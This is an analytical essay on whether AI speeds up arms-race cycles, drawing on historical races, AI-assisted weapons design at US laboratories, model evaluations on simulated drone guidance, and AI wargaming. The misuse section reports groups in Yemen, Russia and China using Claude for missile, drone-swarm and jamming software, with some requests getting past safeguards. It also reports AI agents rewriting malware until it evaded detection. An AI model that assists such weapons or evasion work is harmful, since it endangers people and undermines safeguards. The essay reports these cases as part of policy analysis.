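# Would AI Make Arms Races Faster and Less Stable? Weapons Research, Countermeasures and the Historical Record

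## What an arms-race cycle is, and why AI might shorten it

In November 1859 France launched its first ironclad, a steam warship with iron armour on its sides. Britain, which was still building wooden battleships, launched its first ironclad in December 1860. In *Arms Races*, the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958) counted this exchange as one step in an arms race. He defined an arms race as a competitive peacetime build-up of weapons by two states, or two coalitions, because of conflicting purposes or mutual fear. The build-up has to be reciprocal, so he excluded the US Navy's growth in the 1880s and 1890s, which was apparently not a response to any other navy.

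An arms-race cycle is the time between one side's new weapon entering service and its rival's response entering service. States have begun to use AI to design weapons, run wargames and look for countermeasures, and speeding up this work might shorten the cycle. It might also have little effect, because design is only one part of getting a weapon into service. A shorter cycle would not by itself show that war had become more likely.

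The length of a cycle depends on which events mark its start and end. Both ironclad dates are launches, and a launched hull still needs guns and a trained crew. The length also depends on what counts as a response. Britain launched a comparable ship after thirteen months, but in May 1861 France had fifteen ironclads finished or under construction to Britain's seven, and Britain did not regain its lead until 1866, when it had nineteen to France's thirteen. The cycle therefore lasted about one year if the response was the first ship of the same kind, and six or seven years if it was the return of British superiority.

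### From noticing to fielding

Before a state can respond to a weapon, someone has to notice it. France began a programme to build ten more ironclads in the autumn of 1860, but the British didn't learn of it until the following February. Superiors then have to believe the report. In 1940 the British scientist R. V. Jones told Churchill and senior officials that German bombers were using a radio beam, Knickebein, to find their targets. According to a history from the US National Security Agency, one listener asked why the Germans would need a beam when they had so many ordinary navigation tools.

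Research then establishes whether an answer is possible and what principle it would use. Design turns that principle into drawings, code and specifications, and testing shows whether the weapon works. Production makes it in quantity, which requires factories and materials. The last stage is training and fielding, which puts the weapon, and not just a prototype, into regular service with practised users, spare parts and a doctrine for its use.

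The stages overlap. A failed test sends engineers back to the design, and a rival often starts work before the first weapon is in service. Huntington pointed out that when a weapon takes several years to go from design to quantity production, knowledge of it leaks, and the second power has its own programme under way before the first power can benefit from its lead.

Suppose, for illustration, that answering a rival's weapon takes ten years, four of them spent on research, design and testing. If AI made that work ten times faster, it would take about five months, and the whole cycle would fall to 6.4 years. An unlimited speed-up would still leave six years. In general, speeding up a share *f* of the cycle by a factor of *s* leaves a fraction 1 − *f* + *f*/*s* of the original time, so once *s* is large, the time saved depends almost entirely on *f*.

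That share varies widely between weapons. For attack software, where production means copying a file, it may be close to one. US nuclear forces face long delays in both development and production. *A Misleading Metaphor* (Costlow, Peters and Balzer, 2023) reports that the Air Force will spend more than a decade developing its new nuclear cruise missile before producing any, which leaves AI plenty of room to help. It also projects that the United States will not be able to make 80 plutonium pits, the cores of its warheads, a year until the 2030s. A better design would not remove that delay, because the factories to make the pits would still have to be built.

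A stage can also get shorter because someone skips part of it. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team behind the first US policy on autonomous weapons, gives an example in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Under schedule pressure, the V-22 Osprey aircraft programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard. That hazard later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. Scharre worries that militaries racing to field AI will cut testing in the same way. The cycle would then look faster even though AI had not sped up the testing.

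### Copying and countering

Imitation means building or buying the same kind of weapon as a rival, as Britain did when it answered the ironclad with ironclads of its own. A countermeasure is a device, tactic or system that reduces the effect of an enemy weapon. Against Knickebein, for example, Jones proposed jamming the German beam or sending out bogus beams to mislead the bombers. A countermeasure that somebody has to invent for the purpose is a counter-invention.

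Countering a weapon can be faster than imitating it, because an imitator has to reproduce the whole weapon and usually the industry behind it, while a defender only needs to exploit one weakness. Imitation is usually measured by the adoption lag, the years between a weapon's first adoption by any state and its adoption by a given state. The measure for countermeasures is the response time, from the weapon's first use in war to the first effective countermeasure. Adoption lags are easier to establish. As Huntington observed, counting is usually enough to compare two forces of the same kind, but comparing submarines with the destroyers that hunt them requires judging how well each works against the other.

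Huntington also distinguished between quantitative and qualitative races. In a quantitative race, both sides add more of what they already have. Germany added 25,000 men to its army in 1880, France made far more of its young men liable for service in 1889, and Germany added another 20,000 men in 1890. In a qualitative race, the sides replace one kind of weapon with a better one. The French launched the *Napoléon*, a screw-driven steam battleship, in 1850, and the British had nothing to match it until the *Agamemnon* two years later. AI matters mostly for qualitative races, since research does not enlarge an army.

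### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting AI to make arms races faster and less stable can be set out as a chain:

1. AI shortens research, design and testing.
2. The time saved reaches the armed forces.
3. Rivals also copy and counter faster, so advantages turn over sooner.
4. Faster turnover makes crises and wars more likely.

Premise 1 looks strongest for problems where checking an answer takes little time and money. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) give code-breaking as an example in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, written at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. They estimate that half a dozen mathematicians would need a year and perhaps a million dollars to produce one promising idea for factoring large numbers, the problem on which much encryption rests, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand candidate algorithms in minutes for a few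 hundred dollars. At that price, it does not matter if nearly all the candidates are worthless. They also list shaped charges and the detection of undersea vehicles as suitable problems, but checking answers quickly and inexpensively seems harder there, because at some point somebody has to detonate the charge or take the sensor to sea. Evidence against premise 1 would be weapons programmes that use AI heavily and still take as long as others to get from a requirement to a tested design.

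Premise 2 is about institutions and factories. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet, Makanju and colleagues that the military effect of AI depends mainly on assimilation (*AI and International Security*, OpenAI, 2026). He said a feast is no use if "your jaw is wired shut". *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) adds that if AI research speeds up, human and institutional responses may not speed up with it. The Pentagon has at least recognized the problem. Captain Kyle Dotterrer of the Army Cyber Institute, writing for the Modern War Institute in 2026, cites its directive to integrate commercial AI models within thirty days of their public release. Evidence that designs were finished early but weapons still entered service on the old dates would count against premise 2. An army in that position could still face danger if a rival had learned to procure weapons faster.

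The most direct support for premise 3 comes from AI itself. Dotterrer argues that rivals once needed years or decades to replicate a breakthrough but need only months or weeks in AI. He estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are about three months behind the best models. But a rival that copies a model still has to turn it into a weapon. Dotterrer himself compares AI with the atom bomb, whose physics has been in textbooks for generations but which only nine states have built. He also concedes that the engineering skill needed to fit a model to a military job spreads much less easily than the model does. Premise 3 would fail if adoption lags and response times stayed as long as before, or if AI helped the leader more than the followers, so that leads grew.

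Cycles may also shorten for reasons unrelated to AI. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes smaller wars as testing grounds that show which military AI works and spread it to other states. If weapons change quickly in such a war, the fighting itself may be the cause, so comparing their pace of change with that of slow peacetime programmes could overstate AI's effect.

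Premise 4 rests on several mechanisms. A state that expects to lose its advantage soon may start a preventive war while it still has it. States could also become less certain about who is stronger. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, Scharre noted that a government can count a rival's aircraft but has no good way, short of fighting, to compare two algorithms for controlling drone swarms. He also saw arguments on the other side, such as that better surveillance makes it harder to mass forces for a surprise attack.

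Much of what people fear from military AI is faster fighting, while premise 4 is about how often new weapons replace old ones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), for example, reports the concern that a race would hasten the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Two states could re-equip once in twenty years and still have missile defences that fire before a human can react.

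It would count against premise 4 if, historically, races with rapid innovation had ended in war no more often than slow ones. Huntington went further and thought the record showed that qualitative races end in war less often than quantitative ones. He argued that fast innovation keeps rivals roughly equal because each new weapon starts the contest afresh. But he also held that a race is most dangerous in its opening phase, and his remark that under rapid innovation races are "always beginning, never ending" seems to imply that they stay in that phase.

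### Whether "arms race" is the right name

Opinions differ widely on how much AI will change. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, including new weapons of mass destruction. Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI offer a narrower scenario, as a supposition rather than a forecast, in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster by 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress. Before the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines first deployed, submarine detection would be fifty years ahead of what planners expected at the end of the boats' service. Generous and colleagues make the same general point, that defence programmes and science have advanced at matching speeds and that AI will end this, but Jason Pruet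 is an author of both papers, so they are not independent opinions.

US defence leaders readily describe military AI as a race. Lawfare quotes Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that it "is going to be a race" and that "speed wins". Scharre thinks "arms race" is the wrong term, relying on a 1979 definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace that requires military spending to grow abnormally fast, by more than 10 percent a year rather than the usual 4 or 5. AI made up about $5 billion, or 0.7 percent, of the 2020 US defence budget, and Scharre put the share at roughly 1 percent in 2025. He sees a competition to adopt AI, in which finding the best use for a technology matters more than having it first. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* adds that the companies leading AI development work for profit and are not building weapons.

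Scharre is right that AI spending is small, but spending is a poor test of a qualitative race. Huntington found that new weapons often displace old ones without raising total spending. British naval spending fell from £35.5 million in 1903–04 to £32.2 million in 1908–09, while Britain was introducing the Dreadnought, the battleship that made earlier ones obsolete. By Wallace's threshold, Britain was not racing in those years, yet Scharre himself lists the Anglo-German naval rivalry among the classic arms races. A small AI budget is therefore weak evidence about whether the cycle is getting shorter.

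Brandon Williams (2026), in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, rejects the term for another reason. Williams heads the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for US nuclear warheads and has used AI to help design a flight test vehicle, Aires Tide. In September 2026 he denied that the United States was in an arms race with Russia or China and instead described "a capabilities race", centred on advanced science and manufacturing. He argued that being able to field new nuclear weapons quickly would discourage rivals from trying to gain an edge with novel ones. If rivals respond in kind instead, the result is a qualitative arms race by Huntington's definition. Generous and colleagues, who work at one of his agency's laboratories, also favour constant innovation but warn that it could "invite a destabilizing arms race".

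Costlow and colleagues would drop the term. They want to free US nuclear policy from the fear of provoking a race, but the history they cite still matters. A classified RAND study finished in 1973 found that Soviet and American forces reacted to each other slowly and in ways too varied for any single model. A Pentagon history completed in 1981 found the responses selective, slow and rarely imitative. China kept a small nuclear force for half a century while two other countries had enormous ones. In cases like these there may be no cycle to measure, because no identifiable response ever came. Famous examples, such as the two ironclads, are cases in which someone did respond, so an average drawn from them will make it seem that countries responded faster than they did.

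## AI in weapons design and engineering

Engineers do most of the design work on a missile before anyone builds one. They draw a shape, simulate how it heats up and vibrates, then change the drawing and simulate it again. They also write control software, choose materials and parts, and prepare documents for the officials who must approve the design. Premise 1 is that AI shortens this work. The time saved depends on which of these tasks AI can take over and how long they took before.

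### How AI saves engineering time

Simulation is often the slowest job. A detailed calculation of how heat moves through a nose cone can take a large computer hours. Engineers can instead train a neural network, called a surrogate model, on the results of a few hundred such calculations. It can then estimate the result for a new shape almost instantly. If a full simulation takes time *T* and the surrogate takes time *t* per design, examining *M* designs with a surrogate trained on *N* simulations takes *NT* + *Mt* instead of *MT*.

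Suppose that a full simulation takes ten computer-hours, that training the surrogate requires 500 such simulations, and that the trained surrogate evaluates a design in one second. Examining 100,000 designs would take a million computer-hours with full simulations and about 5,000 with the surrogate, or 200 times less. For only 400 designs, the surrogate would be no help, because its training runs alone would take longer than simulating every design. The surrogate therefore saves time when engineers want to examine a very large number of designs.

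A surrogate model is also reliable only for designs that resemble its training examples. This is a problem in weapons research because the designs that would surprise a rival are often unlike those examples. Engineers therefore run the full simulation on the best few candidates and eventually have to test a physical prototype.

Someone also has to decide which designs to simulate and prepare the input for each run. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, have given this job to a language model. Nuclear Engineering International's *AI speeds up fusion target design* describes a demonstration of their system, MADA, on the tiny fuel capsules used in fusion experiments. The researchers trained the model further on the internal manual for their simulation program, then gave it a hand-drawn diagram of a capsule and a request in ordinary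 language. It wrote the full simulation input, ran thousands of variations on the capsule's geometry and came up with a new design. A capsule that does well in simulation can still fail in an experiment.

The approach also applies outside nuclear laboratories. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Multidisciplinary Design and Optimization (MDO) Agent Driven by Large Language Models*, describe an agent for mechanical design in general. It turns a written request into a three-dimensional computer model, looks up relevant engineering knowledge, and operates the software that checks and improves the design. They call the process semi-automated, so an engineer still takes part.

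AI agents can write and run much of the software that engineers depend on. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL* describes a group of agents that builds and troubleshoots programs for supercomputers, while people check the results. The laboratory has developed a camera system that uses AI to measure 3D-printed parts layer by layer as the printer makes them. The system worked on a part too large for an ordinary CT scan, so AI may save some time in inspection as well as design.

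In materials research, a model trained on known substances predicts which untried ones might be strong or resist heat. A laboratory can then make the ten most promising candidates instead of working through a thousand. Williams lists new strategic materials among the aims of the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and AI tools. Materials discovery will probably take longer than the other methods to affect weapons, because somebody still has to make the new substance in quantity and show that it survives years of storage.

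### Aires Tide

Williams's agency, the NNSA, combined several of these methods when it used AI to design a test vehicle called Aires Tide. The eleven-foot cone carries no warhead and measures the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would undergo on the way to its target. NNSA (2026) announced it on 24 June 2026 as the first tangible demonstration of the Genesis Mission. But work on the vehicle began in October 2025, before President Trump launched that initiative on 24 November, so the project did not start because of Genesis.

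Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* describes how the team used AI to design the vehicle's internal shape and structure, including the positions of sensors and power connections, and to improve its resistance to heat and stress. Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, explained in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering* that the team connected an AI model to its simulation tools. If an engineer wanted a structure that would hold the payload in a particular place without heating up in flight, for example, the AI would run simulations, compare the results and present several options. Engineers previously had to set up each case by hand, which Turner said, presumably speaking loosely, could take up 99 percent of their time. MADA does the same setup work for fusion capsules.

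Williams has said the AI was a commercial model running on classified computers with no connection to outside networks. It was probably OpenAI's o3. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August 2025 that o3 was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network that all three weapons laboratories share. SIGNAL also lists "OpenAI Version 3" among the tools for Aires Tide. If the model was o3, it was already about a year old when the vehicle flew, and newer models might have saved more time.

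The supercomputers contributed separately from the AI. Livermore's El Capitan modelled heat flow and vibration. According to Aerospace Testing International, it ranked as the world's fastest supercomputer in November 2024, at 1.742 exaflops, or about 1.7 billion billion calculations a second. It would run simulations quickly whether an AI or a person had set them up.

3D printing shortened manufacturing. The team divided the final version's fuselage into seven pieces that fitted inside one another, so one machine could print them all at once from Inconel, a heat-resistant nickel alloy. Printing took less than six days. The team had already printed a first prototype in carbon-fibre composite in January, along with several smaller versions. Turner told SIGNAL that with standard manufacturing "it would take us forever". He said private companies had been unable to print the fuselage at the size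 and speed the team needed.

After wind-tunnel tests at Sandia, the team took two smaller vehicles to the US Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah in May and dropped them from a balloon about 32,000 feet up. One drop, on 19 May, used a half-scale version. The vehicles had basic flight controls to keep them stable, and their sensors recorded shock and vibration. NNSA called both flights successful, and the team recovered one vehicle. The eleven-foot version went on display on the National Mall in Washington.

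These tests were mild for a vehicle of this kind. Even without air resistance, an object dropped from 32,000 feet would reach only about 440 metres a second, while an intercontinental missile's warhead re-enters the atmosphere at around 7,000 metres a second. The drops could show that the vehicle flew stably and that its sensors worked, but not that a structure designed by AI would survive the heat of re-entry, which is one of the problems the AI was supposed to help solve.

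### How much of the saving came from AI

NNSA claims the process made Aires Tide "15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing". Sandia's dates imply a smaller gain in speed, of about five times. The laboratories designed, built and tested several vehicles in five months, from October 2025 to March 2026, and such work would normally take about two years.

The flights took place in May, after those five months in which Aerospace Testing International reported that engineers had designed, built and flight-tested the vehicle. The time from October to the drop on 19 May was about seven and a half months. If the usual two years include a flight test, the work was only a little over three times as fast as usual.

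The figure of seven may refer to manufacturing alone. NNSA compared Aires Tide with "traditional manufacturing", and Deborah Frincke, a deputy director at Sandia, said the fifteenfold cost saving applied to producing the vehicles. If so, the figures of seven and five do not conflict, but the figure of seven has little to do with design speed.

Even the fivefold gain cannot be credited to AI, because printing could account for most of it. Suppose the usual two years consist of twelve months of design and twelve of manufacturing, and printing cut manufacturing to one month. Design then took the other four of the five months, making it three times faster. But if the usual split is six months of design and eighteen of manufacturing, design only went from six months to four, making it 1.5 times faster. Both splits fit the published total, and neither NNSA nor Sandia gives the actual split in its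 announcement.

AI would not account for all of the improvement in design either. Aires Tide was a flagship project with access to some of the best computers in the world. Sandia says it was a concept demonstrator "and not for production", which presumably spared the team much of the paperwork and testing that a stockpile component needs. With that support and fewer requirements, a team using ordinary software might also have finished in less than the usual two years.

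To isolate AI's share, the laboratories would need a similar vehicle from a team with the same printer, computers and priority, but without the AI. A vehicle designed by the AI but built in a conventional workshop would also help. Turner told SIGNAL that Sandia has data from earlier work for comparing times and costs. Those records could replace the round figure of two years with a better one, though the earlier projects would still differ from Aires Tide in ways other than the use of AI.

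Faster design does not shorten the time laboratories need to coordinate. Turner said that a main difficulty was getting laboratories in different places to communicate and share design files. Patrick Hylton, the Genesis Mission's chief of staff at Sandia, said that such work could involve as many as 17 national laboratories, as well as production plants.

Aires Tide is good evidence that the laboratories can now take a new vehicle from initial design to first flight in well under a year, but it is weak evidence about AI and even weaker evidence about warheads. Williams, who has a strong incentive to promote the project, expects Genesis to improve warhead designs but writes that warhead development is "measured in years" and that a silver bullet is unlikely.

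### The Chinese bearing tool

On 27 May 2026 the South China Morning Post ran the headline *AI is massively increasing China's new weapon development speed*. A summary under the same title from Observatorio Global UDLAP, at a Mexican university, describes the research behind the claim. Engineers at Chongqing University had built ChatBearing, a system that designs rolling bearings, the rings of balls or rollers that let a shaft turn smoothly. Their paper appeared in *Acta Armamentarii*, a Chinese journal of defence engineering.

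ChatBearing connects a language model to calculation tools and a database of thousands of bearings. It calculates the loads, selects a bearing, predicts how long it will last and corrects errors along the way. The researchers tested it on gearboxes for helicopter tail rotors and wind turbines, and on the drivetrains of electric vehicles. Design time fell from several hours to under three minutes, and the total weight of the bearings also decreased.

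If the job used to take four hours, ChatBearing does it 80 times faster, which is a far larger speedup than anyone has reported for Aires Tide. But if a helicopter gearbox has twenty bearings, designing them all by hand would take only eighty hours, or two working weeks, of a programme that lasts years. ChatBearing would save more time if engineers have to redo the bearings whenever they change the gearbox. They might also use that time to try more gearbox designs, which would make the helicopter lighter but not finish it sooner.

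The evidence for the headline about weapons concerns only one component, bearings. Tanks, missiles and ships all need them, and a country that could automate the design of hundreds of such parts would save a good deal of engineering labour. ChatBearing makes that more plausible, but it does not show that China has developed any weapon faster.

The summary also reports that language models still largely can't be used where China develops sensitive weapons, because those networks are physically cut off from the public internet. China would have to build a separate, secure AI infrastructure, and many of the experiments remain exploratory for now. When the headline appeared, the US weapons laboratories had been running o3 on a classified machine for nine months. China's isolated networks may not remain an obstacle for long, since anyone can install an open-weight model on such a network.

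The newspaper had run a similar headline before. Chen's *AI on its way to replacing humans in hypersonic weapon design* described a system from the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Centre that had identified most of the shock waves in wind-tunnel tests without being told what to look for. Its makers said it could design hypersonic weapons by itself. Identifying shock waves would help engineers who have more test data than they can read, but they would still have to design the weapon. China's classified programmes may be well ahead of what its journals publish, so these two tools are poor evidence for or against a great acceleration.

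### Guidance software in simulation

Software is the part of a weapon that a language model can produce without a factory. In *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, tested how well models write such software. Each model was given a written brief and a fixed number of launches, and had to write code to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle. After each launch, the model received the kind of data a human engineer would collect from a test flight, and it could revise its code before the next one.

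The nine settings ranged from a parked, brightly coloured car in an open field to vehicles that were hard to see or tried to escape. Each model had five trials per setting with twelve launches in each, or 540 launches in total. The score was the share of all launches that hit. Early failures counted, so a model that missed the first six launches in a trial, fixed its code and hit with the other six would score 50 percent for that trial. The table gives the results for four Claude models and for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

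| Setting | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked, easily visible vehicle | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Vehicle moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| All nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

When Anthropic added roadside clutter or changes of speed, Opus 5's hit rate fell from 47 to 30 percent. Against a vehicle in dull colours, its hit rate was 8 percent, and no other model hit the vehicle at all. The settings with camouflage, evasion or decoys remained essentially unsolved. Each setting had only five trials, so the gap between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 may be due to chance, but the gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is too large for chance to explain.

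In a second test, the task was to drop a payload within five metres of a target. When the target stood still, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 succeeded on almost every flight, and Kimi K3, an open-weight model, succeeded on 83 percent. In the hardest setting, with a weaving target and gusts of wind, Opus 5 succeeded on 28 percent of flights and no other model succeeded on more than 7 percent. On this evidence, how far an open-weight model lags depends heavily on how hard the task is.

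A third test asked models to write software that would navigate a drone to its destination under jamming. They had twelve flights to develop the software, and Anthropic then scored it on five flights they had not seen. With an accurate GPS signal, every model except Sonnet 5 completed the route and typically stopped within a metre or two of the destination. When the signal disappeared on the final approach, Opus 5 typically ended fifteen to twenty metres away, and about a third of its flights came within five metres. The two Mythos models ended slightly under thirty metres away, while Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 missed by more than a hundred metres. All the models did badly when a false signal drifted slowly away from the drone's true position, and none succeeded on the longest and most heavily disrupted route.

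For premise 1, the main gap in these tests is that Anthropic did not give the same brief to human engineers, with and without the models, and time them. The 80 percent strike rate therefore does not show how much faster the models make the work. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not directly measure how much the models would help someone. The tests do show that models can now do at least the easier forms of a job that used to require scarce specialists, which suggests they would save time wherever a shortage of specialists was causing the delay.

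The simulator's simple images make the task easier than it would be on a battlefield, but real drones often carry better cameras and dedicated tracking equipment. The models also worked without the internet or a human partner, so Anthropic treats the scores as a lower bound. It concedes that nothing replaces testing on hardware. In the same document, Anthropic uses the results to argue for protecting democracies' lead in AI chips, a policy it has long supported, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the tests.

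### Weapons projects that used Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes six cases in which people used AI models for work on real weapons. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen, and the company found and shut them down over the preceding year. Four involved developing weapons or the software for them, and two involved procurement or intelligence.

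The Yemeni case progressed to a launch. A cell in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle. Its members used Claude in place of human software engineers to develop guidance and control software. They ran several copies at once, assigning one to write code, another to do research and a third to review the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all.

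The cell then test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the members asked Claude to help them work out why. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. It banned the accounts, but by then the cell had built offline simulation tools that did not depend on Claude.

AI seems to have saved this group some time, particularly the time needed to find and train programmers. It may also have helped the group investigate the failure faster. But the group learned that something was wrong only by firing a rocket, and it would have had to build and fire another to test a correction. Like the people in the other development cases, the group already had hardware and some expertise, so AI did not make the programme possible. Anthropic saw only part of the programme and could not compare its progress with that of a similar group working without Claude.

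One of the Russian cases shows how much a small team may now attempt. In mid-May 2026, a group of probable freelancers began work on a swarm of attack drones that would coordinate with one another, choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. They used Claude to write and test code for almost every part of the system. They ran the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards, but this is still a long way from a swarm that works in combat. Anthropic's investigation ended by August, so the work took three and a half months at most. The group claimed funding from the Russian Ministry of Defence, among others, but Anthropic could not verify this.

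A person in China whom Anthropic linked to military research institutions, including the Academy of Military Sciences, built about sixteen software modules for jamming radars and suppressing air defences. The suite went through twelve versions, and partway through the developer changed the default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan, including air bases, an early-warning radar and Patriot missile batteries. The same person was running another AI model on an internal network and connected the suite to it. This suggests that Chinese researchers are working on the obstacle that limits ChatBearing, though it does not prove that they have AI on classified networks.

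Another user in China, probably connected with a defence manufacturer, used Claude to help develop a system for intercepting torpedoes, and much of the work was on documents. Claude helped write some of the control software and drafted the specification and a technical proposal of more than 200 pages for the Chinese navy. After each draft, the user had Claude criticize the proposal as a hostile expert would, then revised it. Anthropic believes that this shortened both the preparation of compliance documents and the usual cycle of human review, though it does not estimate by how much. For a weapon that spends years awaiting approval, faster paperwork might save more time than faster engineering. Officials would still have to read and approve each proposal, however, and they may receive many more of them.

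A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau also used AI mainly for office work. The manager used Claude and other tools to automate the search for suppliers and prices for military and civilian goods, in tenders of about forty items each. This replaced a clerk's work, but the bureau still had to wait for the goods to be delivered.

The clearest case of AI shortening a whole cycle comes from a different part of Anthropic's report, on computer attacks. A Russian-speaking group, apparently connected with state espionage, used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malicious software. When one did, the agents rewrote the software and retested it until it escaped detection. Nearly all the time saved in designing attack software shortens the whole cycle. Anthropic says only that capable attackers can "at least in theory" get past new defences faster than defenders can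 produce them.

The same group stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and took several days to work out the system's design, parts and suppliers. This information would help a state that wanted to imitate the drone, although the state would still need to obtain the parts and build it.

All of these cases come from one company's platform, and Anthropic chose them because they were unusual, so they aren't evidence of how common such work is or how many groups tried AI and gave up. But they include uses of AI at stages of the cycle other than design. In the last of the Chinese cases, a defence intelligence writer with a team of three used Claude to study a rival country's microwave weapon for stopping drone swarms, days after it was publicly disclosed. The writer wanted to identify the device that generates the microwaves and its supplier, so that they could reverse-engineer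 the weapon and develop countermeasures.

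## AI in wargaming and in the search for countermeasures

Once a state understands how a rival's weapon works, its planners can copy the weapon, jam it, move the forces it threatens or leave it alone, and they often use wargames to compare these options. Engineers are using AI to produce some countermeasures, mostly jamming signals and software fixes. Both wargaming with AI and producing countermeasures with it bear on premise 1, that AI shortens research, design and testing.

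### What a wargame is for

In a wargame, people play the sides in an imagined conflict and face the consequences of their decisions. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) distinguish games used to teach from games used to answer a question. Researchers use some games of the second kind to explore an unfamiliar problem, such as a crisis over Taiwan, and run others several times to look for patterns.

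In Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools* (2025), James Miller gives an example closer to arms races, in which a government can simulate how a proposed weapon would affect a future war before spending billions on building it. Miller is a former US undersecretary of defense who works at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a research centre in Maryland that does a lot of work for the Pentagon.

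Most of the time spent on a wargame goes into preparation. A game that takes hours to play can take weeks to design, because somebody has to write the scenario, the intelligence reports and the rules for deciding who wins each fight. Between rounds, referees also have to turn the players' orders into a new situation.

Computer simulations can take even longer to set up. The US military widely uses one called AFSIM, which can run a battle at machine speed. But specialists first have to enter each side's forces and tactics, the terrain and much else, which often takes a team a month or more. Kelly Diaz, who runs one of APL's wargaming programmes, told Breaking Defense that after a week of AFSIM training "I still can't do anything in it".

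### How much time AI saves

APL's GenWar lets users run AFSIM through a chatbot. The user describes a scenario in ordinary English, a language model translates the description into inputs, and AFSIM calculates what happens. If the model makes up something physically impossible, AFSIM should reject it. Breaking Defense reports that the translation takes "minutes, not months".

That figure covers only one step. In *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis*, Johns Hopkins APL predicts that the whole cycle of planning and running a game could fall from months to a few days. By then, it had demonstrated only that it could get a new scenario running in under two weeks, which is at least twice as fast as the usual month or more.

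A second Johns Hopkins APL tool, SAGE, replaces some or all human players with chatbots, which can act as cabinet members, enemy leaders or the referee. With chatbots in every role, APL expects to run "potentially hundreds of wargames in a matter of days". Miller admitted in August 2025 that the all-AI version "loves to go off the rails". Models have improved a great deal since then.

In November 2025 the US Air Force asked companies for wargaming simulations that could run up to 10,000 times faster than real time, which would let it simulate a thirty-day campaign in a little over four minutes. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force aiming to turbocharge wargaming with AI* (2025), it wants AI agents to control tens of thousands of separate units and commanders to review results from millions of possible branches. Defense News' *US Air Force wants AI to power high-speed wargaming* (2025) identifies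 the system as WarMatrix.

The U.S. Air Force first used WarMatrix, its AI-enabled wargaming system, operationally in a game that ended on 27 March 2026. According to the Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability*, more than 150 people took part over two weeks and completed "more than six" moves, each representing a day of fighting. If they completed seven, the game took twice as long as the fighting it represented. Participants presumably spent much of that time talking to one another, and a faster simulator would not shorten those discussions. The Air Force says WarMatrix sped up scenario development, but does not say by how much.

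Refereeing may be easier to speed up. Small Wars Journal reports that AI cut it from hours to minutes in some Air Force exercises. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, describes seminars at the college that tried language models for refereeing. William Marcellino mentions in RAND's *What to Expect from AI in 2026* (2026) tools that help RAND's researchers design better games, but he doesn't estimate the time saved.

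None of this would shorten an arms-race cycle much if planners ran only one game per weapon. Cutting three months of preparation to a week would shorten a ten-year programme by about 2 percent. The larger gain would come from running games more often. A staff that could try twenty possible countermeasures instead of two might drop the bad ones before anyone built a prototype, and avoiding one failed prototype could save years. But that only works if the countermeasures that fail in the games would also fail in real use.

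### Whether more games mean better knowledge

Running a simulation more times reduces the effect of luck but doesn't correct mistakes in the simulation. Suppose a missile defence would stop half the missiles fired at it, but the simulator uses optimistic test data and gives each interception an 80 percent chance of success. The simulated interception rate will typically fall within about 13 percentage points of 80 percent with ten missiles, and within 0.4 points with 10,000. The larger run will still overstate the defence's true success rate by about 30 points.

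More generally, if *b* is the simulator's bias, *σ* is the spread of results between runs and *n* is the number of runs, the expected squared error of the average is *b*² + *σ*²/*n*. A faster computer increases *n* but doesn't change *b*. It could even make planners' decisions worse, because they would know that an estimate from ten simulated interceptions is rough but might trust one from 10,000 despite the same bias.

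Simulator errors become a bigger problem when AI searches for the best plan. The plan that scores highest out of a million may do so because of an error in the simulator, such as aircraft that use too little fuel. GenWar's protection against impossible inputs would not catch this error, because it would be in the simulator's own rules.

Commanders are harder to simulate than missiles. Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the Department of the Air Force, conceded in November 2026 that the service does not really know how to represent the fog of war, even on its own side. Losey (2026) reports in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* that Niewood hopes AI personas of commanders might help. The service plans to use the same AI tools for both sides, though Niewood recognizes that adversaries may think differently. If the same model plays both sides, both may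 share its blind spots, and the game would then miss the kind of surprise that planners most need to find.

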